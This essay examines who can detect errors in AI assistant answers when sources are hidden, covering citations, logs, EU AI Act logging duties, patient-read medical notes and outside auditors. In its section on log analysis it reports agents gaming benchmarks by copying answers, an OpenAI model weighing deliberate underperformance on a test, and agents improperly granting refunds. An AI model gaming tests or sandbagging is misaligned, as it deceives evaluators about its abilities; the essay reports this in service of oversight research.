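# Who can catch an AI model's errors when users cannot see its sources

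## How an answer's sources become visible to some people and not to others

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes text in reply to what someone types or says. Companies have built these models into search engines, phone lines, shopping apps and office software. In many of these products, other software first fetches documents or data, and the model should base its answer on them rather than on its training alone. Sometimes the answer is wrong anyway, and whether anyone catches the error depends partly on who can still see the fetched material. A statement's provenance is the record of where it came from (the documents, data, audio or tool results behind it).

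Three parties are involved. The end user hears, reads or relies on the output. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, runs the model in a product and controls the logs, which are stored records of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer trains the model. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, whereas a train company that uses an OpenAI model for its help line is only an operator. People disagree about whether the operator, the end user or someone outside the company should check the answers. Much of the disagreement depends on what each of them can see, so this section follows one answer from the question to the log.

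### From the question to the log

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, describe how an "answer engine", a search tool that writes an answer instead of listing links, works. The user types a question, and a retriever, which can be an ordinary search engine, finds documents that probably contain the answer. The software puts the question and the documents into one prompt and instructs the model to write a self-contained answer from them, with citations that link statements to documents. The interface then displays the result. The model can still mix in what it learned during training, which may be out of date, and Venkit and colleagues note that attempts to prevent this have had limited success.

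What travels at each step is easiest to see in the instructions that OpenAI gives to programmers. The model decides whether to search at all. Each search leaves an item in the response that records the action: a search, the opening of a page, or a search within a page. After that comes the text of the answer, with a list of the cited web addresses and their titles. All of this goes to the operator's software, which controls what the end user sees, although OpenAI does require any interface that displays web results to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, looked at nine chat systems and found links inside the text in all of them, with further references in a sidebar in six and a footer in five. (Their participants seldom clicked.)

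According to OpenAI, these citations cover only the most relevant references by default. A separate "sources" field returns every address the model consulted, which is often a longer list. The operator has to request this list, and end users see it only if the operator passes it on. xAI, the developer of Grok, lets operators turn off in-text citations and still receive the source list in their own software.

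Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, points out that a system can also retrieve a page without citing it, or cite a page and make no real use of it. Tannenbaum, whose company measures how often brands appear in AI answers, ran 16 questions ten times each through a ChatGPT model with web search. Four of the questions produced no citation in any run, so 40 answers had no source to click. Tannenbaum notes that the model may still have run a search that users couldn't see.

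The log comes last. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. A standard entry includes details such as the model's name, the type of operation and the amount of text processed. Recording the conversation, the retrieved documents and the results of tool calls (requests the model makes to other software) is optional. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. Even an operator that records retrieved documents may get only an identifier and a relevance score for each. In that case, if somebody later edits the page and removes the words the model used, the operator can't recover them from the log.

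Different companies may also hold different parts of the log. A phone assistant can rely on one supplier to transcribe speech, another for the model and another for search. When a model uses Microsoft's web search tool, for instance, the query goes to a Bing service that has its own terms and isn't covered by Microsoft's usual data protection addendum. An operator that wants to reconstruct a wrong answer may need records from several companies, each with different obligations to it.

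### What voice, embedded agents and summaries drop

In Cloudflare's sample code for a voice assistant, one program turns the caller's speech into text, the model searches a knowledge base and writes a reply, and another program turns the reply into speech. The link to the source can be preserved until that last step, but a web address is nearly useless to a listener. Farsang Bence (2026) complained on Microsoft's support forum that an agent read web addresses aloud (*How to prevent Azure AI Foundry agent in voicelive mode*). The accepted answer was to delete the citations before the text reaches the speech software.

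Microsoft's basic voice agents don't give callers the sources of an answer by default. Microsoft's *Use generative answers in basic voice agents* says operators should tell callers that AI generates the responses, that they can consult the references, and that they must verify the accuracy of the answers themselves. But callers can consult the references only if the operator builds a way to do so, such as a menu option they reach by pressing 9. The sample version reads out the name and web address of each reference, so callers who want to check them later have to write them down.

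When an AI agent is built into another product, the source that users cannot see is usually a tool result. Trainline, a British ticket seller, has put an assistant under the passenger's tickets in its app. It answers questions about ticket conditions, issues refunds on request and, by the company's count, handles 88% of queries to completion. To do this, it has to look up the ticket and the rule that applies to it, but the passenger may see only the reply. If the assistant cannot solve a request, Trainline brings its support team into the chat. The company also offers an app within ChatGPT, according to Travolution's *Trainline sets out a personalised, proactive experience*. There, OpenAI presumably has the conversation and Trainline has its own lookups, so neither has a full record of how an answer was produced.

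People read a summary instead of the original. They may have no access to the original (the recording of a call, the working files of an AI agent), or they may have access and never use it. Some systems summarize summaries. "Deep research" tools, for example, search the web and write long cited reports. Typically one agent condenses web pages, another writes notes from the condensed versions, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They checked sentences from each agent in three such systems against that agent's own inputs, counting both invented claims and lost or incomplete citations as mistakes. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. An agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that condensed all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.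 The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports. Working this out required the traces (logs of single runs), because the reports alone don't show where an error began.

### One refund rule, four deployments

The rule in this example is real and comes from *Know your rail rights*, a passenger guide by the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator. Passengers whose plans changed could request a refund on an Off-Peak ticket bought by 31 March 2026 until 28 days after the ticket expired. For tickets bought since 1 April, the request must arrive by 23:59 on the day before the ticket becomes valid. After that, the retailer considers only requests based on exceptional circumstances or disrupted trains, also with a 28-day limit.

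The rest of this example is invented. A passenger buys an Off-Peak ticket in early November 2026 for travel on the 20th, then decides on the 19th to stay at home. The train company's assistant replies that the passenger has 28 days after the ticket expires to claim a refund, but the real deadline is the night of the 19th.

When a text chat links to the rule, the passenger can open the page and compare it with the answer still on the screen. Something close to this happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to an Air Canada page stating that the policy did not allow this. Moffatt relied on the reply, and almost three months later sent the airline a screenshot of it, after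 which a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A saved copy of the answer can therefore matter as much as the source. Although Moffatt could have checked the linked page, the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another, and it ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

On the phone, the passenger has no written answer to reread and no link to the source. The passenger could still look up the regulator's guide and find that the answer was false, but that would not show what the assistant had relied on. Only the operator or its suppliers can compare the answer with its source, using the recording or transcript of the call and the passage that the search tool returned.

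Inside the company's app, the assistant also files the claim. It looks up the ticket, applies the wrong rule, displays a line about 28 days and submits the claim the next morning, some hours too late. The passenger sees that line and, later, a refusal. The company's server had passed the text of the rule to the model as a tool result. If the operator logs tool results, it can compare that text with the displayed line, but the passenger cannot.

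Finally, suppose the company's assistant emails the passenger a summary of the phone call. The passenger now has the statement in writing, but its immediate source is the call. A contact-centre employee who can open the transcript can compare the two. In this example, the comparison wouldn't reveal the error, because the summary correctly reports what was said on the call, which was wrong. The employee would have to check the statement against the rule. Employees also read summaries of this kind. *How AI is transforming ticket retailing*, a set of slides from the British train company LNER, lists an agent that generates contact-centre case notes.

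### Four conditions

These cases differ in who has both the statement and its source. In the text chat, **the user can check**, so the output is user-checkable. With the emailed summary, **a professional in between can check**, but the passenger cannot. ServiceNow's *Citations in Now Assist AI agents* describes a similar division in office software. The citations appear in the panel of the person who runs the agent, so a customer or colleague who later receives the answer depends on that person to pass them on. On the phone and in the app, **only the operator can check**, possibly with help from its suppliers, so the output is operator-only. If the operator kept neither the conversation nor the tool results, **nobody can check**.

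Whether users can see an answer's sources depends on the deployment, not on the model, and an operator can often change it with a setting. The press-9 menu makes a phone answer just barely checkable by the user. Switching off citations in a chat makes its answers harder for users to check.

A log is not quite enough for people outside the company, because the operator can edit it. A regulator or court that reads an ordinary log therefore has to trust the operator to some extent. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define auditing as reconstructing what a system did from trustworthy evidence, and argue that no system can be held accountable unless its design makes this possible. *Right to History* (2026) reviewed a number of frameworks and control tools for AI agents and found none that produced a lasting, tamper-evident record that others could verify independently.

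### Four kinds of error

The record a checker needs also depends on what went wrong.

| Error | How the train assistant could make it | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | It applies the rule for tickets bought before April | The passage it used, and the date of purchase |
| Misreported source | It finds the current rule but stretches the 28-day limit for disrupted trains to every refund | The text of the rule as the model received it |
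| No source (fabrication) | It retrieves nothing and produces "28 days" anyway | A complete log of what the model was given or retrieved |
| Omission | It correctly replies that the ticket is refundable for a fee of up to £5, and leaves out the deadline | The full source, including pages the answer does not cite |

The first three rows all end in the same false sentence. A passenger with the current rule open can spot the error without knowing which of them happened, but the operator needs to know because an outdated page in the knowledge base and a model that invents deadlines require different fixes.

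Wrong sources are hard to catch because the borrowed detail is real. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five matched a number somewhere in the agent's files, but that number belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The obvious automated test, checking whether the number appears anywhere in the files, accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. It would also accept the train assistant's answer, because "28 days" appears twice on the regulator's page. I would not expect the four-in-five share to hold for help desks, because it comes from a single benchmark and research agents produce far more numbers that can be confused.

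*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts incorrect citations into nine categories, from factual slips that are fairly easy to detect to distortions that only someone who understands the source will notice. The stretched 28-day limit is an example of one category, over-generalisation. A working link is enough to catch this kind of error, as long as the page hasn't changed since.

Fabrication is easy to expose when the model also invents the link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with access to real search results still fabricated 3% to 13% of web addresses, and a reader who clicks on one of those finds no such page. Without a link, the checker has to show that nothing in the retrieved material supports the statement, which requires a complete record of that material. An operator that stored only the displayed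 citations cannot tell an invented deadline from one the model took from an uncited page.

When an answer leaves something out, the reader has no false sentence to check. In the study by Venkit and colleagues, 19 of 21 expert participants objected that the answer engines gave one-sided replies to debate questions, even where the retrieved sources covered the other side. One participant noticed that the cited pages discussed both positives and negatives, while the answer gave only the side the question favored. A reader can find that kind of omission by opening the cited pages. If the missing point was on a page the system retrieved but didn't cite, the reader would need the full list of retrieved pages, which by default only the operator has.

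## The case for leaving the checking to the operator

The simplest reason to have the operator do the checking is that it already has the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) supply much of the rest of the argument in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They write about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers and companies use to score AI agents, and they want independent evaluators to see the logs too. But most of their reasons for reading logs also apply to a help line.

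### Why the operator is well placed

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including its instructions and tools. The execution is a loop in which the model writes something, calls a tool, receives the result and decides what to do next, sometimes thousands of times. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade. A caller to the train company hears only the answer, and Kirgis and colleagues write that "only logs reveal how and why".

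The operator also sees many conversations. A passenger who hears "28 days" can't tell whether the assistant slipped once or tells everybody the same thing. Suppose employees read a random 2% of calls (an invented figure). If the assistant makes the mistake in one call, they have a 2% chance of reading it, but if it repeats the mistake in 100 calls, their chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. So such review is much better at finding repeated faults than one-off fabrications. In both cases, the employees still have to recognize the mistake when they read it.

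Once the company knows the cause, it can protect every later caller by deleting the outdated page from its knowledge base, whereas a passenger who looks up the regulator's guide saves only one refund. Some repairs also need testing that only the operator can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and found that some kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

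In principle, operators have people to do the checking. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2025 and analyzed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent, and 68% let it take at most ten steps before a person stepped in. I'd be careful about using these numbers to support leaving the checking to the operator, because about half of the agents served the company's own employees, and the person who made the final check was often the expert using the agent rather than somebody who read logs afterwards. The respondents also probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks.

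Operators also know their business. Kirgis and colleagues write that "deployers know best what risks matter", because their industry, customers and regulators determine what counts as a failure. A train company knows that a wrong refund deadline is worse than a clumsy greeting because it costs passengers money.

Confidentiality is another reason to leave the checking to the operator, since a trace may contain another traveler's details from a shared booking or the company's instructions on when to grant an exception. Kirgis and colleagues expect many developers to object to releasing logs because of privacy and trade secrets, and they think anonymization and restricted access for independent evaluators can meet the objection. This solution works better for outside checkers than for end users, since a company can vet a few evaluators but not every caller. Still, confidentiality doesn't justify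 hiding everything. The Off-Peak refund rule is public, and the company could show passengers that passage without the rest of the trace.

### What a log reveals that an answer hides

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. In examples collected by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that should have researched a question on the web found the benchmark's own data and copied the answer. Others that were asked to fix a software bug found the repaired code in the project's history. One agent that should have run code to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper read text files instead. Anyone who saw only the scores would have credited these agents with skills they hadn't shown. The train assistant could similarly give the correct deadline from its training data without looking up the rule, and passengers would have no reason to complain until the rule changed.

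A score also hides differences between failures. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a branch of the project both fail the task, but only the second does damage. Some customer service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Logs of o3, an OpenAI model, showed that it considered whether to do badly on a test on purpose before it answered honestly, but its answer looked the same as that of a model that had never considered this.

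The paper's most detailed example resembles the train assistant. τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, gives an agent a policy document and a booking database, while another model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues used results from 13 models. Their measure, pass^5, estimates the share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly in all of five attempts. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, gave the logs and the expected answers to two AI judges, and then checked every task themselves.

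Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When Kirgis and colleagues removed these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable, because they had started from tasks with very low scores. The average number of tasks passed barely changed, from 10.4 of 50 to 10 of 25, so the agents can hardly ever have passed a faulty task all five times.

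One of the faults was a cabin upgrade tool that changed only the price. At a real airline, a customer would see a higher charge for the same seat and might well blame the assistant. The log would show that the assistant had called the right tool but the tool was broken. The case for operator review is strongest with faults like this, because the customer can notice the problem but only the company can find the cause and fix it.

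Operators can also use logs to find errors that customers have no reason to report. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade, and an AI judge counted how often the agent gave in and improperly granted a credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models by now, had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

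Reading logs is harder than these examples suggest. By the manual verdicts, the AI judges GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks, but 34% of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and 27% of those Claude flagged were sound. Human reviewers didn't always agree either. A separate manual review by Amazon researchers reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues defend AI judges against the objection that somebody then has to evaluate the judge. They argue that looking for one specific behavior in a finished log is far easier than carrying out the task, and that even an imperfect reading is worth its cost. I find this convincing for a test with 50 tasks, where people can check every flag. A company with thousands of calls a day also has to decide how many false alarms its staff can investigate.

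### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also makes the companies behind a system responsible for its logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. It gives duties to both the deployer (the operator) and the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A train company that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own brand may be both.

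| Article | Who must act | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request | None stated |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system and report problems | "Without undue delay" for risks, "immediately" for serious incidents |
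| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page with the official wording, shows that the Act sets few requirements for what a log must contain. The system must be able to record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance. For other systems, it doesn't mention retrieved documents, so it is unclear whether a log would have to include the passage behind an answer.

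The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. Air Canada received Jake Moffatt's screenshot almost three months after its chatbot gave him a wrong answer, so a log kept for six months would still have existed. If an error surfaced after seven months, the log might already have been deleted.

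National authorities can demand a provider's logs, subject to confidentiality rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies to provide access to their systems and retain data. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT fits the first description, but a train company's assistant built on an OpenAI model doesn't. None of the articles in the table lets end users demand the log.

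Many everyday assistants will fall outside the logging duties. Most stand-alone high-risk systems belong to the areas in Annex III of the Act, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A tool that screens job applicants is an obvious candidate, but a refund assistant probably isn't. The other high-risk group consists of AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Under the July amendment, functions solely for user assistance or convenience don't count as safety functions. In May, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission had issued draft guidance on which systems are high-risk but had yet to issue its guidance on how to comply.

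**As of December 2026, none of the duties in the table applies.** They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules that apply now, including the prohibitions and the rules on general-purpose models and transparency. A system already on the market before those dates will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

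Articles 12, 21 and 26 also set no deadline for reading a log. A deployer must report a risk once it has "reason to consider" that one exists, and a serious incident once it has "identified" one. If nobody reads the logs, these reporting duties may begin very late. The deployer would still have a general duty to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, which could specify how often to read the logs. US rules on medical record systems, by contrast, require regular review of activity logs. The EU may become more specific, because the Commission must publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

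### What the operator would have to do

For the argument to work, the company has to keep the conversation and the retrieved text, which a standard log may leave out.

Somebody also has to read the log in time. The passenger who asks about a refund on the 19th has until 23:59 that night to claim it, so a review the following week comes too late unless the company makes an exception. The review can still protect later passengers, but each day of delay means more of them get the wrong answer first. The case for the operator therefore depends largely on how many logs companies read and how soon.

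Whoever reads the log must understand what it shows. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as when it is unclear who is responsible for a decision or when human oversight breaks down. If a train company employee has to approve each refund decision, the log may record a click on "approve" without showing whether the employee read the ticket rule or just trusted the assistant.

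Finally, the company has to act on what it finds. Correcting the knowledge base is cheap, but it costs more to trace the passengers who missed a deadline because of the assistant, tell them and pay their refunds. The company would have to pay for this, and it also decides whether to look.

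## The case for letting users check for themselves

One argument for letting end users check answers themselves is that they can have a stronger motive than the operator to find errors. A passenger who loses a refund because a company gave the wrong deadline has good reason to investigate, while the company would have to pay for any error it found. Users also know things the operator doesn't, suffer the consequences of an error, and are present when the answer arrives.

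The user's presence matters most when time is short. If the assistant gave its source along with its answer on the 19th, the passenger could still find the mistake before the deadline that night. Every call also has a caller who might notice a one-off error, which a review of a small sample would probably miss.

It is less obvious that users can know something the operator doesn't, since the operator has the logs, but a log can contain the error. Suppose the passenger says that the journey is on the 20th and the speech software writes down the 12th. The assistant's answer then matches the transcript, and an employee would have to play the recording to find the mistake. The passenger would notice it as soon as the assistant repeated the date.

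Users are good candidates for catching errors that hurt them, but they have less motive to report errors that hurt only the company or somebody else. The airline agents in the previous section sometimes refunded customers more than double the correct amount, and a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it.

### Patients who read their own notes

The best test of what users know comes from medicine. Many patients can use an online patient portal to read the note their doctor wrote about a visit. Although they usually have no recording to compare it with, they were present at the visit.

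*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems. Of the 136,815 people invited, 29,656 responded, and 22,889 of those had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes. Among these readers, 21.1% had at some point found what they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling errors. Of those who had, 42.3% called the worst one somewhat or very serious, or about 9% of all these readers.

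Only the patient could have spotted some of the mistakes. A pianist who had gone to the doctor about hand pain found a note recording no pain in the hand. Other patients said their notes described examinations and conversations that had never taken place. Bell and colleagues point to an earlier study that makes such complaints more believable. Researchers compared doctors' notes with recordings of visits by people posing as patients, and some of the findings in the notes had not come up at the visit.

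In other cases, the patient compared two documents. One patient's pathology summary listed two lymph nodes with cancer, but the detailed report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary. According to the patient, pointing out the third node changed the treatment. The patient could not have caught this error from memory of the visit and needed access to the source behind the summary.

Patients in fair or poor health were almost twice as likely as healthier ones to report a serious mistake, even after Bell and colleagues accounted for the number of notes each had read. Sicker patients may look harder because they have more at stake, but their notes probably also contain more that can go wrong. A quarter of readers with a master's degree or doctorate had found a mistake, compared with 12% of those with no education beyond high school. Checking by users may therefore protect some people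 much better than others.

These figures are not error rates, because nobody compared the reported mistakes with the records, and some may have been disagreements between patient and doctor. Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded. The survey also couldn't count the errors that readers missed. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that at least half of electronic health records contain an error, whereas 21% of readers found one, although the first figure is a share of records and the second a share of people. In a smaller survey, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) had noticed errors in their records, a share similar to Bell's.

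Finding an error doesn't mean anyone corrects it. In a Swedish survey of 12,334 people, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*, half of the mental health patients reported an error in their record. Of all the respondents who had found an error or omission, about 42% did nothing about it. Some of Bell's respondents complained repeatedly and got no answer.

Today the note is often drafted by an AI scribe, which records the visit, transcribes it and has a language model write the note for the doctor to review. KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* advises patients to read the result carefully and report errors. There is much less evidence on how well patients do this. In *What Patients Want from an Ambient Scribe* (Norris, Salmi and colleagues, 2026), 14 patients and two clinicians watched role-played visits and then reviewed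 an AI scribe's notes and summaries. They found factual errors and omissions, including a case where the scribe had turned anxiety about the situation into a diagnosis. This shows that laypeople who witnessed a conversation can catch such errors, but the researchers had asked them to look, and the abstract doesn't give the number of errors they caught or missed.

Larger studies have covered other questions. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with a scribe. The patients could read the final notes in the portal, and 70.1% found the scribe helpful, but the survey had no question about whether the notes seemed accurate. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,893 patients before their health system introduced scribes.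 Accuracy was the most common worry, appearing in 39% of the comments about concerns. There still seems to be no survey like Bell's for AI-written notes.

Individual cases show why patients might be good at catching errors. One clinician told TechTarget about a patient whom the scribe wrongly recorded as vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein. Someone who doesn't know her could easily miss the mistake, but she would recognize it immediately. But patients can also be wrong about themselves. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), the family physician Mara Gordon describes a man with metastatic cancer who did not believe he had it, despite several conversations with his doctors. The scribe wrote that he had been misdiagnosed. If Gordon had relied on him to check the note, he might well have approved it.

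Patients also care about errors that doctors could reasonably overlook. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* (2026) recounts a Reddit post by a physician assistant who was on medical leave with a serious illness. AI-written notes gave the wrong dates for the first symptoms and described new problems as old ones. Other clinicians copied the errors into later notes, and the physician assistant had problems with a disability claim. A wrong date may not change the treatment, so a busy doctor has little reason to dwell on it, but it can determine whether the patient receives benefits.

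A medical note is mostly about the person reading it, so a patient can check more of it from memory than a train passenger can of a refund rule. Passengers can tell when the assistant has the wrong travel date or ticket, but they don't know the refund rules by heart. To check the deadline, they need to see the source, as the patient with the two pathology documents did.

### Why the source is missing

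Some answers have no sources because the model never searched. Others leave out sources that the software had listed. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds among 13,929 answers from models that had web search available. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from LMArena, a site where people put the same question to two AI models and compare the replies.

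| Models | Answers without a search | Answers without a clickable source | Median pages in the search log | Median pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 34% | 92% | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 24% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 2% | 11% | 10 | 5 |

Gemini's row is the clearest evidence that hidden sources are partly a design choice. The typical answer came with a log of four relevant pages but cited none of them, so the software that requested the answer already had the list a reader would need to check it. Strauss and colleagues also compared different models on the same questions and found that each additional page a model visited added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model and its settings. They conclude that the design of the search system explains the gap better than technical limits do.

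The close match between the pages GPT-4o visited and the pages it cited may be misleading. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the log, because 7% of the model's citations led to pages missing from it. If it did, users couldn't detect omitted citations by comparing an answer with the log.

The study is mainly about credit for websites, and its figures somewhat overstate the problem for users. Some questions were about games or creative writing, where a missing source often doesn't matter. The answers also came through APIs rather than Google's or OpenAI's own apps, where users may have seen more links. Strauss and colleagues didn't test whether the cited pages supported the answers.

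These models are old, and the products have probably improved. The nine chat systems in Ouyang and Narechania's 2026 paper all put links inside the text, but a quarter of the answers in Tannenbaum's small 2026 test had no links. Nobody seems to have repeated the larger count with current models, so the 92% describes Gemini in spring 2025 and may not hold for Gemini 4.

### Checking without a screen, or with a private source

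The easiest option on the phone is to name the source aloud. The press-9 menu described earlier reads out each reference's web address, which is hard to remember. A better spoken citation would name the rule and its conditions: "Under the rule for tickets bought since 1 April, you must claim by the day before travel." Passengers know when they bought their tickets, so they could tell whether the assistant had picked the right rule. Naming a source in about 12 words takes roughly five seconds, which would add about 14 hours of talking over 10,000 calls. Callers who only want the deadline would have to listen to the source too, unless the assistant gave it only on request.

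An assistant could also make clear whether it is quoting or composing. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that imitate people who have died, recommends that such systems distinguish between replaying a recording, retrieving a passage and generating something new. For a system built on interviews, the source record could be just the date, the topic and the recording. The train assistant could likewise say that it was reading from the company's rules, but the software would need to set that label according to what it had retrieved, because the model could get the label wrong too.

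**Sending the source to the caller's phone** avoids reading a long address aloud. *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery* describes a similar practice in health care, where a scribe turns its clinical note into a plain-language summary. Patients receive the summary through the portal, by email or on paper after the provider has reviewed it. This gives them a written record of the conversation but not the conversation itself, and an error in the note can carry over into the summary. For a refund question, a text message with a link to the rule would be enough. The company would need a phone number and permission to use it, and a caller who is driving couldn't open the link until later. If the subject is private, as in medicine, someone else who sees the phone might read the message.

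Letting users check sooner doesn't require new technology. KFF Health News describes a checkup in Pennsylvania at which the doctor showed the patient, Jeannine Urban, the AI-written summary at the end of the visit. Urban could compare it with the conversation they had just had, while the doctor was still there to correct it. This takes up part of the appointment, which may be why it is tempting to leave the summary for the patient to read later on the portal.

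**A reviewable history** lets users check later. *On the usability of generative AI* (2025) proposes a voice mode in which every spoken reply also stays on the screen as text. The passenger could then reread the answer or show it to the company, as Moffatt did with the chatbot's reply. A transcript shows only what the assistant said, so the history would also have to keep a link to the source or the passage the answer came from.

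Keeping recordings of doctor visits puts patients' privacy at risk, and hospitals often delete them. At Dartmouth Health, the recording disappears shortly after the summary reaches the portal, according to *Will an AI Scribe Improve Your Doctor Visit?*. UC Davis Health deletes its recordings within 10 days and lets patients request corrections to their notes, according to *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout* in Becker's Hospital Review. A patient who reads the note after that can still object, but has only memory to rely on. Hospitals could let patients keep a copy of the recording before deleting their own, though patients would then have to store a sensitive file safely.

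For summaries and agents inside apps, the most useful design is probably to show the source passage next to the claim. In *PersonaCite* (2026), a research prototype, designers interview simulated customers built from real posts on social media and elsewhere. The simulated customers decline to answer when there isn't enough evidence, and a summary after the conversation links each claim to the original material. Ordinary chatbots could do something similar. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight people designs in which tapping a citation or a highlighted phrase opened excerpts from the web page within the chat. People in their interviews and their survey of 1,000 US users considered sources very important but complained about the effort of checking them, and an excerpt reduces that effort.

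Before filing the claim, the assistant in the train company's app could show the date of purchase and the sentence of the rule it had applied. This takes up space on a small screen and adds a step for the passenger. The company's software also still chooses the excerpt. If it cut off the heading, a passage about disrupted trains could appear to support the 28-day answer, so the passenger would still need a link to the full page.

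Finally, an operator could give users **access to their own log on request**. Medicine has done something similar by letting patients read notes once kept mainly for professionals. Bell and colleagues write that note sharing in the US began with 20,000 patients in 2010 and reached more than 44 million by 2020, with support from a federal law on access to health information. But Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, argue that access achieves little unless patients also have an enforceable way to contest errors. They studied clinicians' discussions on Reddit, where one patient with an accent wrote that an AI scribe had misunderstood about half of what they said and nobody had corrected it. The patient said they were hospitalized with a severe form of shingles, but the scribe wrote about HIV.

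A train company could confirm who was asking, remove any other traveler's details, and then provide the transcript, the ticket data and the passage the assistant used. That takes staff time, and the passenger would almost certainly receive these records after the deadline on the 19th, too late to claim under the normal rule. The passenger could still use them as evidence for a complaint.

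## The case for checkers outside the company

Passengers often can't tell when a refund deadline is wrong, and a train company that finds the mistake may have to pay for it. An outside checker, meaning anyone other than the operator and the end user, can avoid both problems. For example, the Office of Rail and Road publishes the guide to the refund rules. Its staff could ring every train company's help line, ask the same 20 questions about tickets and recognize most wrong answers straight away. They would lose no money by finding mistakes, and they could publish the results side by side to show which assistant did worst.

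People debating AI regulation often argue for independent checkers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, cites a BBC interview in which the head of Microsoft AI said there was broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors, who would have access to the companies' systems but not be embedded in the companies. Full Fact agrees, but points out that somebody still has to do the work. So far, publishers, fact-checkers, researchers and annoyed customers have done most of it, and few of them have had any access to the systems.

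### Publishers who own the source

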